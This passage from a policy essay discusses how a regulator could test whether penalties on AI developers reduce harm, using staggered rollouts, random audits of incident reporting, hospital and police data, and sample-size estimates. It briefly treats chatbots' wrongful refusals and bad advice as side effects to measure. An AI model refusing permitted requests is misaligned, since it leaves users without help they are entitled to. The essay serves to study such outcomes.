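Suspending the penalty should stop the payments but not the reporting. If the harm then declines only in the areas where the penalty is suspended, the penalty probably caused it. The data should come from records that companies do not control, because a company that wants relief from the penalty could exaggerate the harm. The statute also has to give the regulator the power to suspend, which CMS lacks under HRRP.

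### With only a few developers

If a rule covers five frontier developers and a lottery picks two to face the penalty first, there are only ten possible pairs. Even if the penalty had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the chosen two had the worst safety records of the five. Collecting more sessions from each company would not change that chance, because the lottery assigns whole companies and there are only five.

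A regulator can instead apply the penalties to only part of each company's operations and compare that part with the rest. Dividing operations by city works well for driverless taxis, especially for things an operator decides locally, such as where cars may stop. But if the operator responds with a software update for its whole fleet, safety will improve in every city and the comparison will miss most of the effect.

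Most chatbots run on the same model everywhere, so staggering the penalty by product may be easier than by region. The penalty might cover coding agents a year before medical chatbots. But if a developer moved its safety staff from medical chatbots to coding agents, the resulting harm to medical users would make the penalty look more effective when the two products were compared. The regulator therefore also has to compare each product with its own past results.

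When developers change a product to reduce incidents, they can also randomly keep some sessions on the old version. This tests the change rather than the penalty, but it can show whether a lower incident count came with more wrongful refusals or bad advice. But it would be wrong to withhold a fix that developers already know prevents serious harm.

Random audits deter concealment and can also be used to estimate what share of incidents a company reports. If auditors find 50 incidents in a random sample and the company reported 40 of them, its reporting rate is about 80 percent. Repeating the audit each year would show whether that rate is changing.

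Hospitals, insurers and police hold outcome data that developers cannot edit. These data are most useful when AI causes a large share of the recorded harm. Suppose a region has 10,000 poisonings a year and chatbots contribute to 1 percent of them. If the poisonings involving chatbots doubled, the total would rise by 100, which is about as much as it varies by chance. To detect the increase, emergency departments would have to ask patients whether they had followed a chatbot's advice.

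### What a regulator can learn in six months

Developers may object that AI changes too fast for such studies. Several of the main studies of deaths under HRRP came out in 2018, six years after the first penalties. An AI developer would replace its models many times in that time.

But the study is about how companies respond to a penalty, and they can keep a habit, such as reading "incident" narrowly, longer than they keep any model. Rapid change also makes a control group more valuable. During the joint replacement trial, Medicare began paying for outpatient knee replacements, and then the pandemic disrupted planned surgery. These changes affected both groups. According to the Lewin Group, the evaluators still had to adjust for differences in local infection rates, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have been almost useless.

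A useful result does not always take years. Finkelstein and colleagues detected the shift away from nursing and rehabilitation facilities using data on operations from five and a half months. Their paper appeared two years later, but a regulator that receives data directly does not have to wait for journal publication.

| Question | What six months can show |
|---|---|
| Do companies understand the definitions and file reports? | A fairly clear answer, from the reports and the first audits |
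| Have they started to classify events differently? | A fairly clear answer, if auditors reclassify a sample from before and after the start |
| Has a common side effect got worse? | A clear answer; detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 5 to 6 percent takes about 7,500 requests per group |
| Has a rare, severe harm doubled? | An answer only for heavily used products, and only if people notice most cases |
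| Are users slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot? | Very little |

Near misses can partly make up for the lack of severe cases. If a near miss happens once every 1,000 sessions, detecting a doubling of that rate takes only about 23,500 sessions per group. But this helps only if near misses rise and fall with the severe harm, which the regulator would have to check as severe cases accumulate.

The regulator could start with a small penalty and make each increase depend on a check like this. A small penalty gives companies less reason to game the indicator, but it may change their behaviour too little for a six-month study to detect. The regulator should therefore base its power calculation on the response it expects from the starting penalty, and repeat the calculation before each increase.
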